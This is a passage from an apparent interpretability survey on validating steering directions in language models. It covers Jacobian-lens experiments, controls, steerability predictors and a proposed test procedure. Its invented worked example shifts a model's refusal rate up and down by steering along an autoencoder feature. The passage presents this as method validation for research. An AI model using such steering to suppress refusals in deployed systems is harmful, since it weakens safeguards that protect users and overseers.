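Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested Jacobian directions more directly in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They connected an image encoder to language models that had learned only from text, by training only a small network between the two. For the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, they computed the Jacobian lens's vector for "cat", averaging over 23 images. They then added this vector to the activations at the parts of an image that showed a dog, scaled to 20% of the typical activation's length there.

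The logit for "cat" rose above the one for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 combinations of image and layer, and the model's written answers also changed to "cat". The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the push hadn't simply broken its processing of the image.

Each control rules out a different explanation:

- **Random direction.** Any push of this size might change the answer.
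- **Unembedding vector.** The output's own direction for "cat" might be enough without the Jacobian.
- **Class means.** The difference between average cat and dog activations might work equally well.
- **Text positions.** The direction might act on the words of the question instead of the image.

The first three controls flipped at most one of the 24 combinations, and adding the Jacobian direction at the text positions flipped none. Another control added it to the image's background, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many combinations that flipped. These results are good evidence that the Jacobian contributed something the other directions lack, although the 24 combinations come from only 12 images.

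The same procedure failed on three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. At most one of 12 answers flipped at any strength, even though the models named the animals correctly without steering. Jacobians computed for a single image or position didn't help, so averaging doesn't seem to be the cause. The Qwen3 models differ from GLM in size, family and training, so the cause remains unclear.

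Lee and colleagues also found that the results depend on the success criterion. On the easiest images, where the two logits were close, even random directions could make one overtake the other. They therefore treat a change in the written answer as the more conservative measure.

### Predictors of reliable steering

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict which behaviours steering will work for. He built difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and measured, for each behaviour, how closely the directions of the differences between individual pairs of activations agreed with the direction of their average. Steering had larger effects and pushed the wrong way on fewer prompts when this agreement was higher, and also when the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the vector.

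Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered the model about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's own direction for a behaviour, since several other vectors may steer the model about as well.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this to six models and 38 datasets. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the spread within the two groups. The correlation was 0.76. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction. Many steering vectors may fail simply because they are poor estimates of the feature direction.

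Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the slope of a logit difference against steering strength. For small strengths, this slope is the average attribution score of the steering vector, so a tangent would be an obvious predictor to compare. They compared only activation statistics, which contain no information about the suffix. The evidence in both studies is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to free text.

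A strong Jacobian response doesn't make a direction good for steering. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found the directions of highest curvature in the loss for a target token. They argue that these are mostly directions along which the Jacobian turns small pushes into large logit changes. The part of a steering vector within the 15 directions of highest curvature made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length. Steering with this part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of prompts across 36 conditions. Removing it from the vector improved steering of generated text in all 25 settings tested.

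The low end of that range is close to chance. On three of the four tasks, the full vector also had the wrong sign at most layers, so the high-curvature part's wrong sign may come partly from the full vector. Even so, power iteration searches for the directions with the largest response, so the results of Azizi and colleagues are a good reason to test those directions before naming them after a behaviour.

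### Random directions and stronger controls

The usual control is a random direction of equal length, but it is a weak control. Shafran and Geva's estimates suggest that the output is sensitive to only about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, so most random vectors have little effect at moderate strength.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) added two harder controls. One shuffled the labels on the training examples and built a steering vector in the usual way. The other used random directions that changed the output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, measured by KL divergence. The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124 on held-out prompts (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the gains for all three controls were near zero. Each control used only 20 directions, so the upper end of the random range is a rough estimate.

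At high strengths, even a random direction can have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of a story category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the higher strengths. Steering towards the category still gave rates 23.7 and 33.9 points higher than the random direction did. It is better to use many random directions, because one isn't enough to measure how much such effects vary.

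### A test procedure

The following steps combine the practices of these studies. They aren't an established protocol.

1. Fix the readout, the layer, the token positions, the step sizes and the criteria for success. Choose a main step close to the distance that activations ordinarily move along the direction.
2. Compute the scores on one set of prompts, and check the tangents numerically.
3. Push along the top candidates on held-out prompts, using several step sizes and both signs. Record the behaviour itself as well as the readout.
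4. Repeat the pushes with random directions of equal length at the same positions.
5. Report every candidate tested, including the failures, and the share of prompts on which the effect had the wrong sign.

Held-out prompts are necessary because the highest of thousands of scores are probably partly luck. Testing both signs of the intervention distinguishes an effect that reverses with the sign from a disturbance that moves the readout the same way in both cases.

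Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 autoencoder features on 200 prompts (all numbers in this example are invented). The readout is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply. Feature A scores 0.30 per unit of movement and feature B scores 0.35. Activations on refused prompts lie about 4 units further along A than those on answered prompts, so the main step is 4 units. To pass, a feature must move the readout in the predicted direction for both positive and negative steps, move it more than any of 100 random directions does, and come within 25% of the tangent's prediction at the main step. The table shows the results for feature A on 200 new prompts.

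| Step along A | Tangent's prediction | Measured effect | Largest effect of 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −2.40 | −1.50 | 0.90 |
| −4 | −1.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| −2 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| +2 | +0.60 | +0.57 | 0.05 |
| +4 | +1.20 | +1.04 | 0.20 |
| +8 | +2.40 | +1.60 | 0.90 |

Feature A passes. At the main step, the measured effects are 83% and 87% of the predictions. At a step of 8, they are only about two thirds of the predictions, so the researcher shouldn't use the tangent to predict the effects of pushes that strong.

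Feature B fails the test despite its higher score. The tangent predicts a change in the readout of +1.4 for a step of +4 and −1.4 for a step of −4, but the readout rises in both cases, by 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. If the researcher had tested only the positive step, B would have looked like a weak success.

The researcher then lets the model write full replies. It refuses 80 of the 200 prompts without a step, 112 with a step of +4 along A, and 52 with a step of −4. With steps along random directions, it refuses between 76 and 85. The +4 step lowers the readout on 14 prompts, and the report should include these prompts.

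These results support the claim that pushing along A changes how often the model refuses, but not that A is the cause of refusal in general. If the readout differs by 6 between refused and answered prompts, and moving 4 units along A changes it by about 1, then A accounts for roughly a sixth of the difference and other directions must account for the rest.

### Screening before intervening

Interventions can overturn a ranking, but screening with tangents and then intervening on only the top few candidates takes about 1% of the work of intervening on all of them. In the worked case, testing each feature takes 1,200 runs of the suffix (200 prompts at six steps), so testing all 10,000 would take 12 million. Screening with tangents takes 200 forward and backward passes. Testing the top five features then takes 6,000 runs, and the random directions, which serve as controls for all five, take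 another 120,000. The evidence for these five features is exactly as strong as if the researcher had tested every feature.

Screening can wrongly discard candidates that matter, such as one half of an interacting pair. Testing a random sample of low-scoring features gives a rough estimate of how many were missed. If the researcher tests 50 and finds no sizeable effects, the share of low-scoring features with sizeable effects is probably below 6%. But 6% of 10,000 low-scoring features is still 600, so the researcher would need a much larger sample to claim to have found every direction that matters. The reliability score can also flag some candidates whose tangents look untrustworthy, but it doesn't detect interactions between candidates.

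Without gradients, one can use fewer runs by intervening on several candidates at once. In Erramilli's small transformer, 12 combined interventions were enough to estimate the effects of all 32 parts, and these estimates predicted the effects of new combinations with an R² of 0.935. This worked because a few parts had nearly all of the effect and the effects roughly added up. It wouldn't work as well if the effects were spread evenly across parts or depended strongly on one another.
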